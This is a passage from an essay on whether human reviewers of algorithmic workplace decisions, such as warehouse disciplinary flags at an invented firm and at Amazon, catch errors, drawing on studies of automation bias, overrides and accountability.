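The same problem affects the figures in Reuters' *Behind Amazon's 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022). In the year to April 2020, Amazon issued more than 13,000 "disciplines" (warnings, suspensions and firings) at its Staten Island warehouse, which had about 5,300 employees, or roughly 2.5 per worker. It issued more than 15,000 at a New Jersey warehouse with about 4,200 workers, roughly 3.6 each, and more than 5,000 at a Connecticut warehouse with about 4,800, roughly one each. The Connecticut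 managers may have been more lenient, or the work there may have produced fewer flags. Because the totals include only disciplines that were issued, a warehouse whose managers rejected nine proposals in ten could have the same total as one whose managers rejected none.

The managers' part is especially important under the 5% rule because the rule always flags the slowest 5% of workers, however fast they work. At the invented firm, that is 200 of 4,000 workers each month. If everyone worked a third faster, the rule would still flag 200 people, and the reviewers would have to notice that few of them had done anything wrong.

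### Six causes and their signs

Any of six causes can lead a reviewer at the invented firm to approve a flag she should have rejected. They need different remedies, so it helps to know how each appears in the firm's records.

| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | She approves flags that other evidence in the same file contradicts |
| Anchoring on a score | Her own ratings stay close to the system's and move when its score moves |
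| Too little time | Approvals rise in busy weeks, and difficult files take no longer than easy ones |
| No information beyond the system's own | Her written reasons repeat the system's figures |
| No authority | Someone reverses her rejections, or the letter goes out anyway |
| A higher personal cost for rejecting | She approves flags that she privately doubts |

Several causes can operate at once, and one can hide another. For example, a reviewer with 30 seconds for each file doesn't have time to find grounds for rejecting it, so she never learns that she also lacks the authority to do so.

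### Deferring to the system

Psychologists first studied automation bias in settings such as cockpits and control rooms. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed that research in 2010 and described two kinds of error. People miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or they follow a wrong recommendation. Both happen at the invented firm. The system doesn't flag the packers who skip safety checks, so nobody looks at them, and the reviewer approves the flag against the packer who did the check. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. They also found that people monitored automation less well when other tasks competed for their attention, as they do for any warehouse supervisor.

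Better software can make reviewers more likely to approve outputs they should reject. In an experiment Fabrizio Dell'Acqua described in 2022, 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 résumés with AI tools of differing quality. Recruiters with the better tool assessed résumés less accurately than those with the worse one. They put in less effort and more often simply accepted the recommendation.

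An employer could therefore pay for better software and see no benefit. Suppose the invented firm's reviewer catches 60% of the 130 wrong flags, so 52 workers get undeserved warnings. The firm then buys software that raises only 65 wrong flags. If the reviewer becomes less careful and catches only 20% of them, 52 workers still get undeserved warnings.

Another weakness is anchoring, in which people who see a number before making their own estimate tend to stay close to it, even when they have reason to doubt it. A reviewer who sees a score of 61 before considering the worker's month may think hard and still end up near 61.

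In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues measured how closely people's choices follow a biased recommendation. For their 2025 experiment, they recruited 528 people in the United States online to choose job candidates to interview. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Four of the résumés were about equally good, two from White candidates and two from Asian, Black or Hispanic candidates, whose names and memberships indicated their race. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Participants chose without help in the first round and then saw recommendations from a simulated AI tool with varying degrees of racial bias.

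Because participants had to pick three people, they nearly always ended up favouring one group. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| Recommendations | Tool favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
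| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed almost no preference with no tool or a neutral one. When the tool was moderately biased, they reproduced its bias almost exactly. They resisted a little only when the bias was total. Hiring experience made no clear difference. In some conditions, even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted their choices a long way towards them.

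The experiment's design limits what can be concluded from this result. The four good résumés were about equal, so following the tool meant accepting its choice in a near tie. The tool never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment did not test whether people approve a recommendation that the file contradicts. The participants were not professional recruiters, and nobody's job depended on their choices. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the study's senior author, Aylin Caliskan, says real hiring data is almost impossible to get.

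Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short. Its results support this well for bias in close calls. If the invented firm's system flagged night-shift workers too often, a reviewer could find each borderline flag defensible and let all of the bias through, because it would be visible only across many files. The results are less applicable to the packer's case, because her signed checklist contradicts her flag and would give a reviewer who opened her file a specific reason to disagree.

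### Too little time and the wrong information

A supervisor at the invented firm who gets an hour a week to review 200 flags a month has about 78 seconds for each. That is enough time to confirm that 840 units divided by 8 hours is 105, but not to phone the packing line and ask what the worker was doing.

More time does not guarantee more scrutiny, though. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each person checked ten figures, and the researchers measured performance on the last seven, four of which were wrong.

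People spent an average of 54 seconds on the wrong suggestions and 55 on the right ones. In a simple comparison, those who took longer were no more accurate. Slower workers were more accurate in a statistical model that adjusted for differences such as age and attitudes, but they also changed more figures that had been right. So a firm can learn something about how carefully a reviewer checked a file if approval took five seconds, but much less if it took a minute.

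The kind of mistake mattered far more than the time. Participants caught 82% of suggestions with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column of the table. They caught only 31% of those that broke the rules on which emissions to count, although every screen showed a summary of those rules.

The packer's flag resembles that last kind of mistake. If the system had recorded 480 units instead of 840, her rate would have been 60, and a reviewer who compared the record with the scanner log would probably have noticed the error. But the recorded figures are all correct, so only a fact from outside the system's data, such as the signed checklist, would reveal the mistake.

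Amazon's "seek to understand" conversation addresses this problem because the worker can supply facts that the scanner doesn't record. Its value depends on what the manager does with the answer. Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023), which the campaign group Foxglove put online, is internal guidance for the Staten Island warehouse on "time off task" (TOT), the total of the longer gaps in a worker's scanning. Each shift, managers look for the worker with the most TOT, talk to them, and subtract time lost to real obstacles, such as errors in the labour records. A total of 30 to 59 minutes leads to a first written warning, and two hours in a day leads to dismissal.

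The guidance includes a template for the warning, with a space for the obstacles the worker mentioned, followed by a sentence describing the behaviour as a violation of company standards. Managers used the template only after deciding with human resources that a warning was justified. But the finished letter would read much the same whether the manager had weighed the explanation or merely typed it in. Anyone checking later whether the conversation had made a difference would need the notes from it, which human resources should keep, according to the guidance.

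### Authority and the cost of rejecting

A reviewer with enough time and information still needs the power to act on what she finds. Ibrahim Diallo's director knew the computer was wrong about him but could not stop the guards. Less dramatic cases are probably more common. A reviewer may only be able to recommend a rejection, or a supervisor may resubmit the same worker's name the next week.

The Staten Island guidance was sound in one respect, because a manager needed approval from human resources to issue a warning but apparently not to excuse someone. However, it let a manager who had excused the worst "offender" for a good reason move on to the worker with the next highest total. But Stephens swore that nobody else would be disciplined in that case. The guidance is undated, so practice may have changed between the two documents. If managers did move on to the next worker, rejecting one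 flag could lead straight to another, and the number of warnings might hardly fall however carefully managers listened.

Firms can also discourage rejections by making them more work. Beck and colleagues tested this by requiring half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants accepted more wrong suggestions than the others did, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared in the statistical model.

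Whether that is harmful depends on how many outputs are wrong. The invented firm has 130 wrong flags and 70 right ones. If a longer form raised its reviewer's approval rate by 10 percentage points for both kinds, 20 more workers would get warnings, 13 of them undeserved.

In the same experiment, a bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, perhaps because it was so small. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, because they let fewer mistakes through. This is only a correlation, and more than half of the participants had not taken the survey on attitudes. Still, it may be a mistake for an employer to pick the software's keenest supporter to review its flags.

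In a warehouse, rejecting an output can add much more work than typing in a number. Suppose the invented firm's reviewer needs 1 minute to approve a flag but 20 to reject it, because she has to phone the supervisor and write a justification. If appeals are difficult, as in the earlier example, workers overturn only 14% of wrong warnings, and she spends 30 minutes explaining each one they overturn.

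approving a wrong flag: 1 + 0.14 × 30 ≈ 5 minutes

rejecting it: 20 minutes

Even when the reviewer is certain that a flag is wrong, approving it saves her 15 minutes. Approving wrong flags would take as much of her time as rejecting them only if each overturned warning took up more than two hours. Many people would spend the 20 minutes anyway because they care about treating a colleague fairly, but a firm that relies on this is asking its reviewers to act against their own interests 130 times a month.

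### When managers do overrule the software

Amazon's managers don't automatically defer to software. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which relays a Business Insider investigation, describes managers who repeatedly overrode a system that recommended how many people to assign to each area. They thought it didn't account for urgency or individual workers' strengths, and that it might leave their own areas short of staff. Some used loopholes to add hours.

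IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the same investigation, adds that managers asked engineers to switch the automation off. Amazon began to track manual changes more closely, and an internal planning document listed enforcement as the goal for 2026. Amazon rejected the story's premise. It said it was testing the tool in a few US warehouses, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the document dated from early in the planning.

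These managers had two advantages over someone reviewing disciplinary flags. They could see the warehouse floor, and they would suffer if the software was wrong, because a short-staffed area misses its targets. A mistaken warning mostly harms the worker, not the manager who approves it. This may explain much of the difference, although staffing and discipline differ in other ways too. The managers also may not have been right. The internal documents describe overstaffing and hidden hours, and *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) reports an experiment in which keeping a person involved made decisions less accurate.

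*Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight* (Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr, 2025) reports an experiment that compared management by a person, by an algorithm, and by an algorithm that a person oversees. Its preliminary finding is that adding human oversight to algorithmic management can improve decisions and increase workers' trust in the arrangement.

The finding on decisions is evidence that oversight can make a real difference, at least under controlled conditions, where an overseer may have no backlog and no boss with a target. The finding on trust is less clearly good. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises the possibility that oversight creates unwarranted trust. A worker who believes that someone has read her file carefully has less reason to appeal, which protects only the firm if nobody has read it.

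### Quasi-automation

In a 2019 article, *Liable, but Not in Control?*, the technology policy researcher Ben Wagner used the term "quasi-automation" for systems that include a person only as a rubber stamp in an otherwise automated process. His examples include Facebook's content moderators and police checks on air passengers. Wagner assesses whether a person has any real influence by looking at conditions such as their time, information, training and authority. Shortfalls in most of these also cause wrong approvals at the invented firm.

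Reviewers might keep approving outputs they should reject because a firm that cites their involvement to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR has little reason to check whether they ever disagree with the software.

A firm can also drift into quasi-automation without planning it. Suppose a supervisor reviews 20 flags a month and has 13 minutes for each. The firm adds sites and new kinds of flag until there are 200 a month, but it does not give her more hours. She now has 78 seconds for each flag, although the written procedure has not changed.

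It is hard to say whether Amazon's process fitted Wagner's description. By the lawyer's account, nobody even rubber-stamped the final dismissals in Baltimore, whereas Stephens described a later process in which managers did far more than that. Without knowing how often managers overrode the system and whether they were right to, we can't tell from the public record where a typical warehouse stood between the two accounts.

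### Whether the reviewer takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, blaming the nearest human protects the technology's reputation at that person's expense. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which many people stressed the operators' errors more than the design of the automation.

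A later case seems to fit even better, although the human deserved some of the blame. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. In surveys about hypothetical crashes, published in 2020, Edmond Awad and co-authors found that people blamed the human driver more than the automated car when both had made a mistake.

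A reviewer who approves a bad flag in algorithmic management seems unlikely to be held liable in court. The Amsterdam court ruled against Uber, not the staff in Kraków who had looked at the drivers' cases, and the Dutch regulator fined the company. California's SB 947 penalises employers. The Royal Commission on robodebt directed its harshest criticism at ministers and senior officials, not the staff who handled the cases.

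Blame inside a firm is harder to observe. When Reuters asked Amazon about old write-ups, including a reprimand for six minutes off task, the company acknowledged that some managers had wrongly disciplined workers instead of coaching them. This explanation blames individual managers and omits the system that measured the six minutes, though it may be accurate. According to Stephens, only workers with more than 30 minutes off task could face discipline, so if that rule already applied in 2018, the manager disciplined someone the rule exempted. Nothing in the account indicates whether any manager faced consequences.

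Reviewers who expected to be blamed for wrong approvals would have a strong reason to read the files, which would change the result of the calculation above. Elish's crumple zone is therefore compatible with the habit of approving everything only if reviewers don't foresee the blame or have no time to avoid it. The invented firm's reviewer probably worries more about wrongly rejecting a flag. If the worker then causes an accident, she alone made the decision, whereas she can defend approving a wrong flag by pointing out that the system recommended it.

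## When a reviewer's changes make decisions worse

A reviewer has some reason to hesitate before rejecting a flag, because the flag may be right. How likely that is depends on how good the system is. At the invented firm, 130 of the month's 200 flags are wrong, so a reviewer who decided each one by tossing a coin would on average stop 65 undeserved warnings and 35 deserved ones. If both mistakes count equally, that is better than approving everything. But in the earlier example where 800 workers merit a warning, the system flags 700 people rightly and 106 wrongly. Tossing a coin would then do worse than approving everything, because it would on average stop 53 undeserved warnings and 350 deserved ones.

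Rejecting a flag reduces the expected number of mistakes only if that flag is more likely to be wrong than right. Almost any reviewer can find such flags when the system is poor, but when it is good she needs information that the system doesn't have. A firm can set a lower threshold for rejecting flags if it thinks an undeserved warning is worse than a missed one. If it is three times as bad, rejecting makes sense once the chance that the flag is wrong passes 25%.

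### Managers and judges who overruled the software

The best-known workplace evidence on harmful overrides is *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), a study of 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (lowest). Managers saw the rating but could hire any applicant. The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, because half left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

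The test itself helped, since people hired after its introduction stayed about 25% longer. The researchers then counted exceptions, meaning cases where a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red one while a yellow or green one did. Among managers at the same location, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with stays about 6% shorter. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have had better hires. Output per hour, available for about a quarter of hires, was no better for managers who made more exceptions, so they did not seem to be giving up long stays for productive workers.

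Some applicants whom a manager passed over were hired there in a later month, so how long they stayed could be compared more directly with how long the person chosen over them stayed. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only about 4% longer, and that estimate is uncertain.

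Hoffman and colleagues had no record of job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after every green one had declined would look like an exception. The result held in cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes that explanation less likely. But these managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A warehouse supervisor who sees a packer every day may know much more about her.

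Later work suggests that such averages can hide a few people who override well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city, who see a software recommendation before deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Cases were assigned to judges roughly at random, so the researchers could estimate how many released defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if each judge had released the same share of people but followed the software. When they overrode the software, nearly 70% of the judges did no better than chance. Overall, 90% did worse than the software and 10% did better.

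The better and weaker judges overrode the software about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so counting overrides would not have distinguished the two groups of judges. They differed in how they used facts the software lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

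People may also overrule good advice because they distrust algorithms, a tendency that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if it had outperformed a person. But Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Experience may explain part of the difference. A new reviewer at the invented firm might trust the flags too much, then see how many are wrong and start rejecting the 70 good ones too.

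### Experiments on people working with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as a difference in standard deviations:

*g* = (average result of people with AI − average result of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The losses came in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a reviewer of flags does.

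Which side was stronger mattered a great deal. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, but when the AI was stronger, adding a person made its results worse. Two tasks from a single earlier study, with the same design and an equally accurate AI, illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

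Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. If the invented firm's reviewer sees only the system's figures, she is probably closer to the people judging hotel reviews, but if she also has the packer's signed checklist, she is closer to the birdwatchers.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022–23, so it seemed possible that the losses were fading. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern of losses with generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that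 also tested the AI alone. AI agents also did most of the review's searching and data extraction, with only small checks by the researchers.

In the newer studies, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it supports the split suggested earlier between rules that software checks and questions that a person answers.

Human involvement can also improve results. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, beat the model alone. They also did better than they had alone on questions the model could not solve, which the paper attributes partly to their drawing out useful answers and checking them for errors. Current models are much stronger, so people may now have less to add. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports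 that combined diagnoses from people and AI models were better than those from either alone, because the two make different mistakes.

### A recruiting study in which the combination did best

A reviewer's effect also depends on what the organisation wants to improve. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examines gender balance in recruiting at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an algorithm has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, whom they may check or skip.

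The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025, with about 1.35 million contacts. Recruiters skipped the recommendations for 21,695 vacancies and checked them for 37,070. The search results hid names, photos and gender, so the researchers used the gender that candidates had reported or inferred it from their first names. They then calculated, month by month:

parity ratio = share of available women contacted ÷ share of available men contacted

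A ratio of 1 means women and men were equally likely to be contacted. Under a common American rule of thumb, anything below 0.8 is unacceptable, though Kaya and Bogers use the rule only for illustration.

| How candidates were chosen | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
| Recruiter alone, skipping the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiter who checked the recommendations | 0.854 |
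| – candidates from the recommended list | 0.791 |
| – candidates from the recruiter's own later searches | 0.876 |

The row for the algorithm alone is hypothetical. It assumes that Jobindex automatically contacted the top recommended candidates, the same number as the recruiter actually contacted. With equally large pools of men and women, the algorithm alone would have contacted about 70 women for every 100 men, compared with 81 for recruiters alone and 85 for recruiters and the algorithm together.

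Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is more than the sum of its parts. That may be too strong, because recruiters chose which vacancies to check, often according to difficulty and industry. The algorithm's own top picks were also slightly more balanced for the checked vacancies (0.710) than for all of them (0.699), so the two groups probably differed from the start. The size of the advantage is also unclear, because the gap between the combination and recruiters alone is 0.063 in the paper's text but only 0.041 when calculated from the averages in its results.

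The evidence that recruiters corrected the algorithm is better. For the same vacancies, the algorithm's top picks had a ratio of 0.710, while the people recruiters chose from its list had a ratio of 0.791. Balance also improved at each stage of the recruiters' review, with the ratio rising from 0.734 among the candidates they viewed to 0.783 among those they clicked on and 0.854 among those they contacted.

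By contrast, participants in the experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues described earlier mostly copied a biased tool. Jobindex's recruiters had the advantage of not seeing gender and being able to search the whole database. Human choices may still have caused the algorithm's bias, since Kaya and Bogers suggest that it learned from a period when recruiters could see names and photos.

The ratio compares candidates with everyone in the database, not with those qualified for each job, so it can't show how much of the gap was unfair. Jobindex also doesn't know who was hired. But candidates' positive responses did not fall as balance improved, which is some evidence that recruiters were not giving up suitable matches.

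### A reviewer with other aims

The discussion so far assumes that the reviewer wants what the organisation wants. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*. They distinguish a strategic decision-maker, who sets the aims and chooses the algorithm, from a practical decision-maker, who approves or changes its recommendations. At the invented firm, senior management is the strategic decision-maker and the reviewer is the practical one.

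The main example is an employment service that uses software to recommend training for job seekers. A caseworker may know something relevant that the software doesn't, but may also be prejudiced or not know what the service is trying to achieve. Suppose the service wants to help groups that employers have long overlooked. A caseworker who gives training places to whoever is most likely to find work could predict every case correctly and still defeat that aim.

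Tschiatschek and colleagues tested the idea on a standard set of 506 housing records, using a model with weights for two fairness aims. A wide range of weights produced nearly the same decisions, differing in at most 1% of cases. They conclude that a reviewer who changes very few outputs can obscure the values that management chose. The result could equally mean that the exact weights often matter little. In another test, more worrying for employers, correcting the model's decisions to match the historical record made the fairness measures worse because the record was biased. No real reviewers took part, so the tests show that these effects are possible but not how common they are.

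Reviewers who share the firm's aims can also fail to achieve them if each sees only part of the workforce. Suppose one of the invented firm's sites employs 800 women and 200 men, and another employs 200 women and 800 men. A strict reviewer at the first site warns 8% of each sex, and a lenient one at the second warns 2% of each. Each reviewer treats women and men alike, but across the two sites 6.8% of women and 3.2% of men get a warning.

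A line manager with favourites is a simpler case. Suppose he reviews 40 of the firm's flags, 20 of them on people he likes, and he waives those 20 and approves the rest.

| | Favoured staff | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 20 | 20 |
| Workers who merit a warning | 7 | 7 |
| Warnings sent | 0 | 20 |
| Undeserved warnings | 0 | 13 |
| Deserved warnings waived | 7 | 0 |

Whether a wrongly flagged worker gets a warning depends entirely on whether the manager likes her. He can still look like a careful reviewer, because he rejects half of the flags and 13 of his 20 rejections are right. He makes 20 mistakes (13 wrong approvals and 7 wrong rejections), while someone who approved everything would make 26. If his favourites are mostly men, or mostly from one ethnic group, the firm may also be breaking discrimination law.

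A reviewer who favours some workers may not mean to. He probably talks more to the people he likes, so he hears about their broken scanners and safety checks but not about anyone else's. Asking every flagged worker the same questions would correct this, whereas deliberate favouritism requires a different reviewer.

Reviewers' own risks can also lead them to act against the firm's aims. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received software recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, apparently because judges had less to fear from a mistake when the software had recommended it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model the same problem, treating a recommendation as a default that decision-makers have a disincentive to depart from. They argue that designers should account for this when deciding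 what to recommend.

Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend telling reviewers which values the organisation wants to realise and showing them current figures for decisions across the whole organisation. The two site reviewers above could then have noticed the gap between women and men. The researchers also want clear limits on what a reviewer may change, and a careful look at the reasons when a reviewer often departs from the system's recommendations.

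### Ben Green's objection

Even a well-meaning reviewer may help to keep a bad system in use. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People mostly cannot do the oversight that the policies expect, and the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look legitimate and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. In a 2025 Financial Times interview, summarised in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green said that overseers have many cases and little time.

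This could easily happen at the invented firm. If workers complain that the packing rate penalises them for doing safety checks, management can reply that a person reviews every flag. The reply is true, and it lets the firm keep a measure it would otherwise have to defend or change. If a wrong warning gets through, management can blame the reviewer.

The concern has a little experimental support. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites Sele and Chugunova's work, mentioned earlier, as evidence that keeping a person involved also increases AI uptake. If so, human review could make people more willing to use a system while making its results worse.

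Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review that case through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

An employer has no electorate, but it could put the evidence to a works council or union that has the power to refuse. The invented firm could run its system for two months without sending any letters, investigate the flags, and check whether its reviewers reject the mistaken ones. This would take time and money, and the result might not hold at another site. The demand for evidence should also apply to managers working without the software. If they issue even more undeserved warnings, keeping the software out until the evidence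 for it is perfect would leave workers worse off.

### What the replies answer

Defenders of human review can reasonably answer the finding that people with AI do worse than the better of the two alone by saying that accuracy is not the only aim. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing the combination with people alone makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. The Platform Work Directive, for instance, lets only a human close a courier's account, so it is enough there that software helps the person decide better than they would alone.

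But the reply doesn't justify every override that lowers accuracy. Angelova and colleagues tried several other definitions of what judges might be trying to prevent, including one that weighed the social cost of different offences, and got similar results. An employer that says its reviewers serve another aim should name that aim in advance and check whether their changes further it, as Kaya and Bogers did with gender balance.

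Some information reaches only a person, which also answers the objection that overrides usually make decisions worse. The best judges improved on the software by using such information well, and the packer's reviewer can do the same if she asks about the missing hour. This reply weakens as firms record more, because software with a record of the safety check could leave out that hour itself. But a firm that has promised to respect privacy will not want to record everything, so a person will still need to find some facts.

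Accountability is the strongest answer to the argument that a system should decide alone once it is more accurate than people. A worker who loses her job can reasonably want someone who has considered her case, can explain the decision and has to answer for it, even if the software makes fewer mistakes on average. Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position* states the principle as "efficiency does not replace accountability". In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein (2026) lists better performance, the value of human agency and locating responsibility as aims of oversight, but says it is difficult to show that oversight achieves them or what they are worth.

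Green objects that oversight places responsibility on the wrong person, and accountability alone doesn't answer that objection. To answer it, the invented firm would have to make the owner of the packing standard, who can change it, responsible for the 130 wrong flags a month.

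## Setting up a review that can change the outcome

At the invented firm, whoever is responsible for the packing standard can prevent many of the 130 wrong flags a month by correcting the measure. Reviewers have to catch the rest one at a time, and they can do that only if the firm gives them enough time, facts the system lacks and the power to stop a letter.

Most of the evidence on how to set up such a review comes from laboratories and hospitals. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of tools for responsible AI and finds that many propose a design or a prototype, while fewer test one in realistic conditions. An employer will therefore have to try most of these measures on its own cases.

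### Choosing which outputs a person checks

Whether an output needs a person in, on or over the loop depends on how much harm a wrong output would do, whether the firm could undo it, how many outputs there are, and whether relevant facts are missing from the data. Suppose 10 of the firm's 200 monthly flags recommend dismissal because the flagged worker already has two warnings.

| | Shift allocation | Bonus score | Dismissal flag |
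|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if wrong | A bad week, or more if it keeps happening | A month's bonus | The worker's job |
| Can the firm undo it? | Until the shift starts | Yes, with back pay | Only partly |
| Number a month | 80,000 shifts | 4,000 scores | 10 flags |
| Facts outside the data | Sometimes, such as childcare | Often, such as training a colleague | Nearly always |
| Place of the person | On and over the loop | On the loop | In the loop |

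Reviewing each shift for even one minute would take more than 1,300 hours a month. Software can enforce the 11 hours of rest by itself, a supervisor can handle the exceptions, and someone can check each quarter who gets the night shifts.

The bonus is harder to handle because if low scores cost 400 workers their bonus, a 45-minute review of each would take 300 hours. The firm could instead send those workers their figures a week before payday, and have a reviewer open the file if the worker objects or the score has dropped sharply since last month. The second trigger matters because many people with good grounds to object never do. In the EU, losing a bonus may count as a significant effect under Article 22 of the GDPR, and a person may then have to take a real part in each of these decisions.

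Rules like these determine what a reviewer sees. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, so appointing competent people is not enough. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, suggest that a tool could set aside obviously fair outputs so that the reviewer has fewer to read. This saves time, but the reviewer won't see problems in the outputs that the tool wrongly sets aside. For example, the tool could class a packer who skips her safety checks as obviously fine, and her case would not reach the reviewer.

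### What 5 minutes and 45 minutes allow

Reviewing all 200 flags takes

200 × 45 minutes = 150 hours

200 × 5 minutes ≈ 17 hours

The larger budget is roughly one full-time job. The table shows how a reviewer might spend each.

| Task | 5-minute review | 45-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file and repeat the calculation | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Look up signed checklists and approved absences | – | 7 minutes |
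| Phone the supervisor | – | 10 minutes |
| Talk to the worker | – | 12 minutes |
| Decide and write down the reasons | 1 minute | 10 minutes |

Only the longer review would turn up the signed checklist that clears the packer from the earlier example.

A short review also leaves people more dependent on the system. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathology experts moved from their own first estimate towards an AI's. On average they moved about halfway, so someone who estimated 40 and then saw the AI's estimate of 60 would end up near 50. They moved further under time pressure.

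At $60 an hour, the thorough review costs $9,000 a month and the quick one $1,000. Suppose the thorough review catches 104 of the 130 wrong flags and the quick one 26. The firm pays about $100 for each of the 78 additional undeserved warnings it prevents. If all 78 workers would have complained under the quick review, and each complaint took two hours to sort out, the firm would have spent 156 hours on complaints, more than the 133 extra hours the thorough review takes. But most wrongly warned workers don't complain, so a firm that looks only at its own costs will choose the quick review.

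### When the hours are not there

Suppose the firm will pay for only 60 hours of review. Spread over 200 flags, that is 18 minutes each, enough to read the file and phone the supervisor but not to hear from the worker as well. The firm could instead review 80 flags for 45 minutes each, but it would then have to decide what happens to the other 120. This table assumes that a 45-minute review always reaches the right answer.

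| What the firm does with 60 hours | Deserved warnings sent | Undeserved warnings sent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews 80 flags at random and sends the other 120 letters | 70 | 78 |
| Reviews 80 flags at random and lets the other 120 lapse | 28 | 0 |
| Requires stronger evidence, so that the system raises only 80 flags, and reviews them all | 48 | 0 |

The default for unreviewed letters makes the biggest difference. If letters go out unless someone stops them, a shortage of reviewers hurts workers. Requiring approval before a letter goes out shifts the harm to the firm, which misses warnings it would have issued and so has a reason to pay for more review hours. A lapsed flag must also be removed from the worker's record, or it will lower next month's score without anyone having checked it.

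A stricter threshold does better than a random selection here because I have assumed nothing unusual about who scores lowest.

That assumption fails if the measure is faulty. A worker who packs 120 units an hour but spends two hours of her shift on other duties has a recorded rate of 90. A colleague who packs throughout the shift has a recorded rate of 105. Lowering the cut-off from 110 to 100 would clear the slower packer and still flag the faster one.

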